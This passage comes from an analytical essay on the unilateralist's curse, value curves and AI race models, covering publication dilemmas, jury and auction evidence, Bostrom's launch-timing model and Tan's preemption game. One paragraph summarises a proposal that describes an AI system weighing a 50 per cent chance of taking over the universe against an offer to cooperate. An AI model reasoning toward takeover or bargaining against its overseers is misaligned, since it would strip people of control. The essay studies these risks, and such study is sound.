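2. Nobody else publishes with probability e^(−*a*) if publication is harmful and e^(−3*a*) if it is good. Silence is therefore e^(2*a*) times as likely when publication is harmful.
3. A scientist's own favourable signal gives odds of three to one that publication is good. She is indifferent only if the silence of the others exactly cancels this, so e^(2*a*) must equal 3, which makes *a* about 0.55.
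4. Someone therefore publishes a harmful discovery with probability 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42 per cent. Nobody publishes a good one with probability e^(−1.65), or 19 per cent.

If fifteen scientists simply followed their signals, at least one would publish a harmful discovery 99 per cent of the time, and with more scientists this would become practically certain. In the equilibrium, the risk levels off as scientists are added. The post concludes from this that the original result depends on irrational agents, and it is right on that point.

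But at 42 per cent the problem is far from solved, and the post calls the rational scientists "still rather lousy". Averaged over good and harmful discoveries, a very large group makes the wrong decision 31 per cent of the time, whereas a scientist with no colleagues would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among fifteen less than 2 per cent. Knowing about the curse stops the scientists from being systematically too hopeful, but it doesn't give any of them the information that the others hold.

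The figures also depend heavily on the stakes and the quality of the evidence. If publishing a harmful discovery is twice as bad as suppressing a good one, a very large group publishes 18 per cent of harmful discoveries and suppresses 54 per cent of good ones. If the stakes are equal and the signals are right 90 per cent of the time, it publishes 24 per cent of harmful discoveries and suppresses 8 per cent of good ones.

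### Is the best shared strategy stable?

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that if all actors use the shared strategy that is best for the group, no single actor can improve the expected result by departing from it, even if that strategy calls for caution. The proof assumes that the actors have identical preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate.

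The proof relies on the actors being interchangeable. When one of *n* actors changes its strategy, the expected result changes by about as much as if every actor had made one *n*th of that change. At the best shared strategy, no small joint change would improve the expected result, so no individual change would either.

When the best strategy involves chance, as it does for the scientists, the equilibrium is weak, which means one actor can change its own probabilities without making the result better or worse. If one of the fifteen scientists starts publishing after every favourable signal, the group still makes the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, because the extra harmful discoveries she publishes exactly offset the good ones she no longer suppresses. If two of them do it, the figure rises to 33 per cent, and if all fifteen do, it rises to 49 per cent. A scientist who thinks she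 is the only one departing from the strategy has no reason to stop, so the equilibrium does little to prevent several scientists from departing from it at once.

Armstrong also points out that the actors might do better if they took different roles. If the scientists agree beforehand that one named person will decide and the rest will stay silent, they are wrong 25 per cent of the time, which beats the random strategy for any group of three or more. But the correction was attractive because it seemed to need no such agreement.

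### Do people make the correction?

The reasoning is unusual enough that few people may follow it in practice. The economist Thaler (1988) observed that the winner's curse can't occur if all bidders are rational, but that bidding rationally can be difficult.

The evidence from juries is mixed. Under a unanimity rule, any juror can prevent a conviction, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A strategic juror should therefore sometimes vote to convict even when her own evidence points to innocence. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that individuals in laboratory experiments did take this into account. But the experimental juries produced fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, whereas Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted more.

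Guarnaschelli and colleagues explained both findings with a model in which people make mistakes. One plausible reason is that under unanimity a single mistaken vote to acquit decides the verdict, so mistakes tend to protect the innocent. In a unilateralist situation, the corresponding mistake is to act. A group could therefore correct its estimates fairly well on average and still act too often, because one member's mistake is enough to cause the action.

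Other experiments suggest that people adjust by voting strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* adds to this evidence, using larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt than existing studies. Standard jury experiments tell participants how reliable their signals are, which real voters don't know. Li and Suzuki (2015) left this information out in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, and their participants still voted strategically. That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, who don't know exactly how reliable their safety tests are either.

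Oil companies seem to bid more as the theory predicts. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (2003), Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter studied US government auctions of offshore drilling leases from 1954 to 1970. Each company paid for its own imperfect information about how much oil and gas a tract might hold. The economists used the bids and the tracts' eventual value to test whether companies had allowed for the winner's curse. They concluded that bidders were aware of it and that their bids were largely consistent with equilibrium.

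Awareness of the curse can also discourage useful activity. In *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) examined when companies in the same kind of auction could profitably collude. They showed that when an item is worth the same to everyone, fear of the winner's curse can keep bidders from bidding at all, so some worthwhile sales never take place. Similarly, developers might all withhold a beneficial system because each reads too much into the others' caution.

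AI developers probably won't correct for the unilateralist's curse as well as oil companies correct for the winner's curse. An oil company bids on many tracts and finds out what is in the ones it wins, whereas a developer makes few comparable decisions and may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Juries and auctions also resemble the unilateralist's problem only in structure. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) designed eight experiments to test the problem itself, in which everybody who can bring about an event has the same goal but different information about whether the event serves it. Some of the experiments put scenarios to elected policymakers and doctors, who are closer than the usual volunteers to the people who make such decisions. The paper opens with the example of a team that synthesised and published the genome of horsepox,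 a relative of smallpox. Other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon, but a team in that position can rarely tell whether others considered the same step and rejected it.

### What a laboratory would need to know

The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 are calculated for actors who know the prior and the typical size of the errors, and who know that the errors are independent and that everyone else is using the same rule. An AI laboratory deciding on a release knows none of this with much confidence. It has no long record of comparable releases from which to form a prior. It also may not know how many rivals could do the same thing. The exact number matters less once there are several, because the threshold rises by 0.54 from one actor to two but by only about 0.13 from four to five.

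How much an actor can infer from the others' silence depends on how they make decisions. In the example with three scientists, suppose one receives a favourable signal and the other two stay silent. The chance that publication is good is then 25 per cent if the silent two follow their own signals, 50 per cent if they publish on 70 per cent of favourable signals, and 75 per cent if they never publish. A laboratory that thinks its rivals are bold when they are cautious will read too much into their restraint and may hold back something useful.

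Silence is also weaker evidence if the others may never have considered the question. Suppose the two colleagues would follow their own signals, but each had only a 50 per cent chance of having studied the matter. The chance that publication is good is then about 60 per cent instead of 25 per cent, and the scientist should publish. Rival laboratories may likewise be silent because they haven't built a comparable system, or because a release wouldn't suit their business.

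Talking would remove much of this guesswork. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because people start from different priors and can't easily make their honest estimates known to everyone. In some cases, the actors would also have to share the very information whose disclosure is in dispute.

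In his 2016 response, Armstrong recommends the correction mainly to companies large enough to bring an innovation to a great many people at once, because a popular but harmful product would be hard to regulate away. Smaller companies need it less. He concludes that large companies shouldn't rely on their first judgement, not that they should refrain from launching. He also warns about who checks that judgement, noting that when critics challenged experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. Such reviewers would be a poor guide to what an independent group had concluded.

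Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the full calculation will usually be infeasible, since people's reasoning is limited and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number. But an inexact threshold can still help. If five actors each require an estimate of only 0.5, less than half of what the theory recommends, the chance that someone launches an initiative worth −1 falls from 58 to 29 per cent, and someone still launches an initiative worth +1 more than 99 per cent of the time.

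## Does linear value make the overestimate worse?

The basic model treats each actor's estimate as a single number, however the actor reached it. A developer's estimate of a bold plan depends on how it counts value as well as on the facts. People with linear views have more reason to gamble on a vast future. They are also more prone to the unilateralist's curse when they are unsure how large the payoff would be, though the simplest argument that they are more prone to it in general fails.

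### Break-even probabilities

Suppose a developer can accept a decent future or gamble on the best possible one, and a failed gamble means catastrophe. Let catastrophe be worth 0 and the best future 100. The break-even probability is the chance of success at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the decent future:

break-even probability = value of the decent future ÷ value of the best future

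If the decent future makes good use of a tenth of the resources, it is worth 10 out of 100 on a linear view, and the gamble is worth taking if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. On a concave view, the decent future might be worth 90, because it already contains most of what people care about, so the gamble is worth taking only above 90 per cent. At even odds, the gamble is 40 points better on the linear view and 40 points worse on the concave one, although both developers have the facts right.

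When any developer can gamble alone, the most willing one decides for everybody. Suppose a plan has a 40 per cent chance of success, and five developers estimate that chance with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If all five need a 50 per cent chance to break even, at least one wrongly goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. If they instead break even at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, which has the same average, at least one goes ahead more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The developer that breaks even at 10 per cent has the most linear values. It nearly always goes ahead, and by its own values it is right to. Unilateral decisions therefore favour linear values as well as optimism, and linear values have this effect even when nobody overestimates the chance of success.

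Safe offers are also less likely to dissuade an actor from a gamble if it values resources linearly. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems less likely to rebel, describes a system that believes it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. If it values them on a sufficiently concave curve, about $394 would be enough, even if it thought it had only a 51 per cent chance of being paid. The proposal suggests that similar risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. A developer with linear values and reasonable odds would likewise refuse a modest but secure share of a good future that a developer with concave values might accept.

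### Does a larger scale mean a larger bias?

A linear view can put an astronomical value on the future, and estimates of that value can easily be wrong by astronomical amounts. It may seem that the most optimistic actor must then overestimate by far more than it would if the values were modest.

But multiplying every value by the same constant changes nothing in the model, because only the size of *V\** relative to the errors matters. If *V\** is minus one billion and the errors have a standard deviation of one billion, at least one of five actors goes ahead 58 per cent of the time, the same as when *V\** is −1 and the standard deviation is 1.

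The scale is also arbitrary. Forethought defines value through gambles: a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50-50 gamble between the near-best future and extinction is better than the other future for certain. Such comparisons fix the ratios between differences in value, but not the unit. Multiplying all the values by a billion wouldn't change any choice, just as measuring a distance in millimetres instead of kilometres doesn't change the distance.

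A lower break-even probability doesn't necessarily increase the bias either. Suppose actors estimate the chance of success with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A plan with a 5 per cent chance of success falls 5 points short of breaking even on the linear view above, as does a plan with an 85 per cent chance on the concave view. Actors wrongly gamble on different plans under the two views, but equally often. A single actor does so 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 58 per cent of the time.

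### Errors about the size of the prize

The scale objection assumes the errors grow only because the unit has changed. It doesn't apply when people are unsure how large the best outcome would be, because the value curve then determines how much that uncertainty affects the decision. Very large upsides are probably the hardest outcomes to estimate, because nobody has seen a near-best future and its value depends on how many resources people could reach, what they could do with them and how good the results would be. A bound on value limits how wrong such an estimate can be.

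Suppose the choice is between a decent future worth 10 and a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of a future worth 100. The gamble has an expected value of 5, so taking it is a mistake. Everyone knows the odds but has to estimate the value of the better future, and their errors follow a lognormal distribution. The errors multiply the true value, so an estimate is as likely to be double the truth as half of it. With a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, about two thirds of estimates fall between 37 and 272.

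1. An actor gambles if 5 per cent of its estimate is more than 10, which means that it must put the prize above 200.
2. It must therefore overestimate by a factor of more than 2, which is 0.69 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale.
3. One actor does so 24 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 75 per cent of the time.
4. If the actors know that value is capped at 100, none of them can think the gamble is worth more than 5, so nobody gambles.

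These figures may partly reflect optimism built into lognormal errors, because the occasional enormous estimate pulls the average above the truth. If the average estimate is correct instead of the median, the figures fall to 12 per cent for one actor and 46 per cent for five, so uncapped actors still make many mistakes, while capped actors still make none.

The cap prevents the mistake only if it is fairly low. In this example, any cap up to 200 works, but a cap of 1,000 makes no difference, because everyone who values the prize above 200 still gambles. The cap also has to be accurate. If the best future were really worth 1,000, a 5 per cent chance of it would be worth 50, and people who wrongly believed in a cap of 100 would turn down a good gamble.

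A concave view without a cap gives partial protection. The next table compares the linear, square-root and bounded curves from earlier, with a decent future that uses 10 units of resources well and a best future that uses 100. Actors misjudge the 100 units with the same lognormal error as before. To make the comparison fair, each row uses a chance of success that makes the gamble worth half as much as the decent future.

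| View | Value of decent future | Value of best future | Chance of success | One actor wrongly gambles | At least one of five does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 100 | 5% | 24% | 75% |
| Square root | 3.2 | 10 | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| Bounded (maximum 100) | 50 | 91 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |

On the square-root view, overestimating the resources by a factor of 2 raises their estimated value by a factor of only about 1.4. An actor would have to overestimate the resources by a factor of 4 for the gamble to look worthwhile. On the bounded view, even infinite resources would not make the gamble look worthwhile.

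The differences disappear if the actors know the size of the prize but misjudge the chance of success. With the same lognormal error in that chance, one actor gambles wrongly 24 per cent of the time under all three views, and at least one of five actors does so 75 per cent of the time. It is probably easier to mistake 5 per cent for 10 per cent than 27.5 per cent for 55 per cent, so people with linear views may still do somewhat worse. But if developers mainly disagree about whether a system is safe, their value curves affect which gambles they take much more than how badly they overestimate them.

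Shrinking estimates towards a prior would also help, but only if the actors had some idea of how valuable near-best futures usually are.

A mistaken gamble generally loses more value on a concave view than on a linear one, but fewer people are tempted to take it. Suppose someone gives up a decent future for a 5 per cent chance of the best one, which is worth 100. The expected loss is 5 if the decent future is worth 10, as it might be on a linear view, and 85 if it is worth 90, as it might be on a concave view. But someone who valued the decent future at 90 would take the gamble only if they mistook the 5 per cent chance for one above 90 per cent.

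The linear view makes mistakes about the prize more likely, but whether it does more damage overall can depend on how the damage is measured. With five actors, these mistakes destroy an average of 38 per cent of the decent future's value on the linear view and 18 per cent on the square-root view. As a share of the best future's value, the average loss is 3.8 per cent on the linear view and 5.5 per cent on the square-root view.

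### Fussy and easygoing views

Whether a decent future is worth 10 or 90 depends partly on which futures one counts as nearly ideal. In Forethought's essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best humanity could feasibly achieve, and "easygoing" if it counts a wide range. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5. More precisely, a view is fussy if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely, say below 1 per cent, in a world that survives but tries no harder than today to bring about the best outcome.

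Linear views are fussy because they require both scale and very particular uses of resources. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, if the other galaxies went unused. Some uses of resources may also be far better than others. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the gap between the best uses and the rest is even larger across all the minds that technology could create, a universe full of happy and free people could still fall far short of what was possible.

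A view can also be fussy without being linear. Forethought gives a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the best feasible future scores about 0.48, but a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. On those numbers, someone should give up the 75th-percentile future for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction if the chance of success is above 7 per cent.

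Even a low ceiling on value doesn't guarantee an easygoing view. If one totals good and bad separately and caps each total, a star system's worth of suffering can spoil a civilisation that spans the accessible universe. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling gives an easygoing view, but Forethought finds this approach implausible because, when huge amounts of good and bad cancel out, one small extra utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into one close to ideal.

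A developer with a fussy view may see little value in a decent future shaped by others. Suppose it believes that its own plan for the world's resources would create a hundred times as much value as a rival's. Even if the rival's future would be peaceful and rich, the developer would gamble on any chance above 1 per cent of carrying out its own plan. Several rivals could each reason this way about the others. Each would also be relying on its own estimate of a very large and uncertain prize, and a linear view makes the overestimate worse in that situation.

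That reasoning assumes other people's futures will stay far from the developer's ideal. Forethought doesn't claim they will, because people might come to agree on what is best, or trade so that each gets most of what they value. If trade secured even 30 per cent of what the developer wanted, the developer's break-even probability would rise from 1 to 30 per cent. A developer might also gamble because the default looks hopeless, but that is a separate motive, which arises in debates about pivotal acts.

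*Optimization and its Discontents*, a critical essay from the Cosmos Institute, describes MacAskill's later attempt to avoid some of these gambles. His "saturationism" holds that additional lives add less and less value once enough similar lives exist. He adopts it partly to reject the conclusion that a large enough prize makes any improbable gamble better than a guaranteed good outcome. The essay points out a difficulty with how the theory treats suffering. If suffering also saturates, a trillion tortured lives may count for no more than a billion, but if it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision and the theory no longer avoids the wild gambles.

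A developer that isn't sure which view is right has no neutral way to average them. Forethought illustrates this with two options:

| | Near-best future | Happy, free society limited to the solar system | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the developer divides its confidence equally between a view on which value is unbounded, a view on which it has a ceiling but no floor, and a view on which it has both. To average them, the developer has to decide how much is at stake on each view. If it treats the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on all three, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. If it scales the views so that the value of outcomes varies equally on each, the safety-focused option is slightly better. If it scales them by comparing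 two views at a time and matching the judgements they share, the upside-focused option is far better.

Forethought finds it implausible to assume that all views agree about the best feasible future, partly because of what that would have implied in the 1920s. Astronomers then began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using the method that relies on this assumption would have responded by giving the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about outcomes of a known size. The other methods are also open to dispute, so two developers could agree on the facts and have the same moral doubts, yet make opposite choices.

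### How much extinction risk do different curves accept?

Jones (2023) calculated in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. His model has a single planner who wants to maximise total welfare, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise. But the model does show how widely people's views on taking a gamble can differ even when they agree on the odds.

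In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run it. Jones calls the growth and risk figures illustrative and says that the risk figures are made up. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as

annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ annual growth rate

Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about 6 years of average consumption, since people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, the planner should run the AI until that value has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (*γ*). A *γ* of 0 gives a linear curve, a *γ* of 1 gives a logarithmic curve, and higher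 values bend the curve more sharply. Above 1, the benefit from consumption has a ceiling.

| Curve | Years of running the AI | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner should not run the AI at all under any of these curves. A planner with a linear curve would never stop at either level of risk, because each extra year raises consumption by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of survival. Expected value would keep growing while extinction became practically certain.

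The logarithmic curve implies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction even though it is concave, so concavity alone doesn't ensure caution. In Jones's results, caution depends mainly on whether the curve has a ceiling and how close people already are to it.

In his second model, people face a single risk of extinction, when they first adopt the technology. The model also allows for an economic "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

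| Curve | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 per cent risk. Life today is worth 6, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. This gain would justify a risk of one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever. But consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and that growth provides part of the gain, which halves the acceptable risk.

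Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than a quarter even when *γ* is 2 or 3. Jones explains that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, whereas the utility from extra consumption is capped.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Suppose there is a singularity and *γ* is 2. When Jones discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates don't change, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future generations benefit from the longer lives. The 91 per cent figure depends partly on the assumption of a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan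 justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

Jones's curves apply to each person's consumption, and he adds up welfare across people without applying another curve. A developer could therefore accept his most cautious curve for individuals and still value the future linearly, if it expected new resources to support more people instead of making each person richer. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse than that, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

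### Accepting risk for people alive today

The case for accepting a large risk can rest on the interests of people who already exist, without appealing to linear value or distant galaxies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only those interests. It compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die if nothing changes.

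He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it increases the average number of years people can expect to live if

(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is about 97 per cent. This calculation is linear in years of life and depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent, so a developer that overestimated medical progress could still accept far too much risk.

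Bostrom also tries a concave curve for the value of years of life. The one he takes from health economics is only slightly concave and lowers the limit from 97 to 93 per cent. A square-root curve lowers it to 83 per cent. Even if no lifespan could be worth more than twice as much as 40 years, the limit would still be close to 50 per cent. A person would reject most such gambles only if they thought 40 more years would provide nearly everything worth having from life. Bostrom considers a similar view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, and argues that people who hold it mistake the hardships of old age for a cap on the value of living.

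He leaves out future generations, so he doesn't present the result as a complete case for going ahead. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reply that appears to be his says he would not endorse its moral stance, all things considered. These qualifications can get lost. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised the argument under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

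Most of the paper is about when to launch, not whether to. Waiting allows time for safety research, but people die in the meantime. In the basic version of Bostrom's timing model, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the current annual death rate of 1 in 40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, which roughly equals what people would lose by waiting. If the risk halves each year, they should wait until it is about 3 per cent. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent.

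The acceptable risk is lower for humanity as a whole. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. One reason is that a person's chance of dying in any given year is much higher than humanity's chance of extinction, so the individual loses more by waiting. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the overall risk, because selfish actors might launch sooner once their systems were somewhat safer.

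By similar reasoning, people with the same moral view can prefer different launch dates. Bostrom expects the best date to be earlier for people who are old, sick or poor than for those who are young and comfortable. If several developers can each launch alone, the one with the earliest preferred date decides for all of them, even if each has judged its own interests correctly.

Mistakes about the pace of safety research can have the same effect. Suppose the current risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent and safety work reduces it by 10 per cent a year. On Bostrom's basic model, the best policy is to wait about nine years. A developer that wrongly believes the risk is falling by only 1 per cent a year would launch at once, even if it agreed with the others about the current risk and the value of existing people's lives.

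## How does competition between developers change the decision?

In the cases so far, a developer gained nothing by launching before the others. Real developers compete, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Competition can cause premature launches even if every developer knows the risks exactly, unlike the unilateralist's curse, which requires errors but not competition.

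### Errors without rivalry and rivalry without errors

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each launch a powerful system. If the system is safe, whoever launches first gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose 100. If both launch, each is equally likely to be first, and the outcome depends only on the first system launched. The table gives each developer's expected result, with A's listed first.

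| | 40% risk of catastrophe | 60% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither launches | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A launches | +20, −40 | −20, −60 |
| Both launch | −10, −10 | −40, −40 |

At a 40 per cent risk, a launch by either developer gives the two of them an expected total loss of 20. If they aren't rivals and each wants the best total, they should launch only if the risk is below one in three. The unilateralist's curse can still affect them if they misjudge the risk. If their estimates have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each launches by mistake 25 per cent of the time, and at least one of them does so 44 per cent of the time.

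Now suppose that both know the risk is 40 per cent, but each cares only about its own result. If B waits, A gets 20 by launching and 0 by waiting. If B launches, A gets −10 by launching and −40 by waiting. A therefore does better by launching in either case, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither developer makes a mistake, but both launch and expect to lose 10 when both would have been better off waiting.

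Competition and misjudged risk are more dangerous together than separately. At a 60 per cent risk, rivals who know the facts can both wait, because launching alone has an expected payoff of −20. Well-meaning developers who misjudge the risk would also nearly always wait, because they launch only if they put it below 33 per cent, and at least one of them makes that mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. But a self-interested developer launches if it puts the risk below 50 per cent, and at least one of two makes that mistake 29 per cent of the time. If the other developer finds out in time, it does better to launch too, even if it knows the true risk, because its expected payoff is −40 if it launches and −60 if it waits.

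### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team takes the precautions that best serve its own interests. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

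A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the team's "enmity" towards the rival. When *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. The best safety level balances two effects:

1. Cutting *s* by a small amount, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *ε* × *s* × *e* ÷ *μ*.
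2. The team would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases. The loss is *ε* ÷ *n*.
3. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to the maximum of 1.

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. The next table applies the paper's formulas at an enmity of 0.5. When *μ* is 1, the full range of capability counts as much as the full range of precautions, and when *μ* is 6, the range of capability counts six times as much.

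| What each team knows | *μ* = 1, two teams | *μ* = 1, five teams | *μ* = 6, two teams | *μ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean a higher chance of disaster. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

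Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's, the leading team cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. This complicates the usual advice to share information. Sharing evidence about danger can help developers correct each other's errors, which weakens the unilateralist's curse, but revealing their progress may intensify the race.

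Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Trust can have a large effect. With five teams, *μ* at 1 and no information, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to zero.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

One might still expect a sufficiently terrible outcome to deter everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In this model, two players, such as the United States and China, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected results are

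leader = (1 − *S*) × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*

follower = *S* × *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

Here *V* is the value of a safe system, *π* is the probability that the system is safe, *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower, *D* is each player's loss from a catastrophe, and *I* is the leader's investment. More time for safety research raises *π*, with diminishing returns.

A player prefers leading to following when the first result is larger than the second. The term (1 − *π*) × *D* appears in both, so it drops out of the comparison, and a player prefers to lead whenever

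*V* > *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*)

Under competition, the size of the catastrophe no longer affects a developer's decision. The follower suffers as much as the leader if the system is unsafe, so holding back gives it no protection. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and the investment costs 10. The table shows how valuable the system must be to pass three tests.

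| Test | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The leader's own expected result is positive | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The two players' combined result is positive | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan's "suicide region" lies between the first two thresholds. If *V* is 25 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each player would rather lead, at a loss, than follow at a greater one. Raising *D* leaves the first threshold where it was and pushes the second one up, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's formal proposition subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, which gives the wrong sign, but the conclusion is correct.)

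A benevolent planner would use the third threshold, which counts *D* twice, once for each player. So even a leader who refused to deploy at an expected loss to itself would deploy too early. Tan's planner considers only the players in the race, and counting harm to bystanders would raise the threshold further.

In nuclear deterrence, a state that refrains from a first strike normally survives. It therefore compares striking with peace, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reluctant it is to strike. A player in Tan's race instead compares deploying with letting the rival deploy.

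That comparison is the model's most important assumption. The model has no outcome in which both players wait. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the alternative to leading would be worth 0, the second threshold would apply, and *D* would deter after all. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes its rival is accelerating.

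Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts people to the danger, would do little to slow the race, because raising people's estimates of *D* doesn't move the first threshold. But the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25 if the disaster persuaded both players that such systems have a 40 per cent chance of being safe instead of 80.

### Believing that one's own system is safer

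The two players in the basic version agree about safety. Tan then supposes that a player believes its own system has a higher chance of being safe, *π*₁, than its rival's, *π*₂. If the winner takes everything,

advantage of leading over following = *π*₁ × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*₁ − *π*₂)

The last term is the "saviour premium", the harm that the player thinks it would prevent by deploying first. *D* no longer cancels, and a larger *D* now favours deployment. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 per cent. If *D* is 100, the player will deploy a system worth more than 6.25, compared with 12.5 before. If *D* is 200, the threshold is zero, and if *D* is any higher, the player would deploy even a system with no economic value. The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore be the most eager to race.

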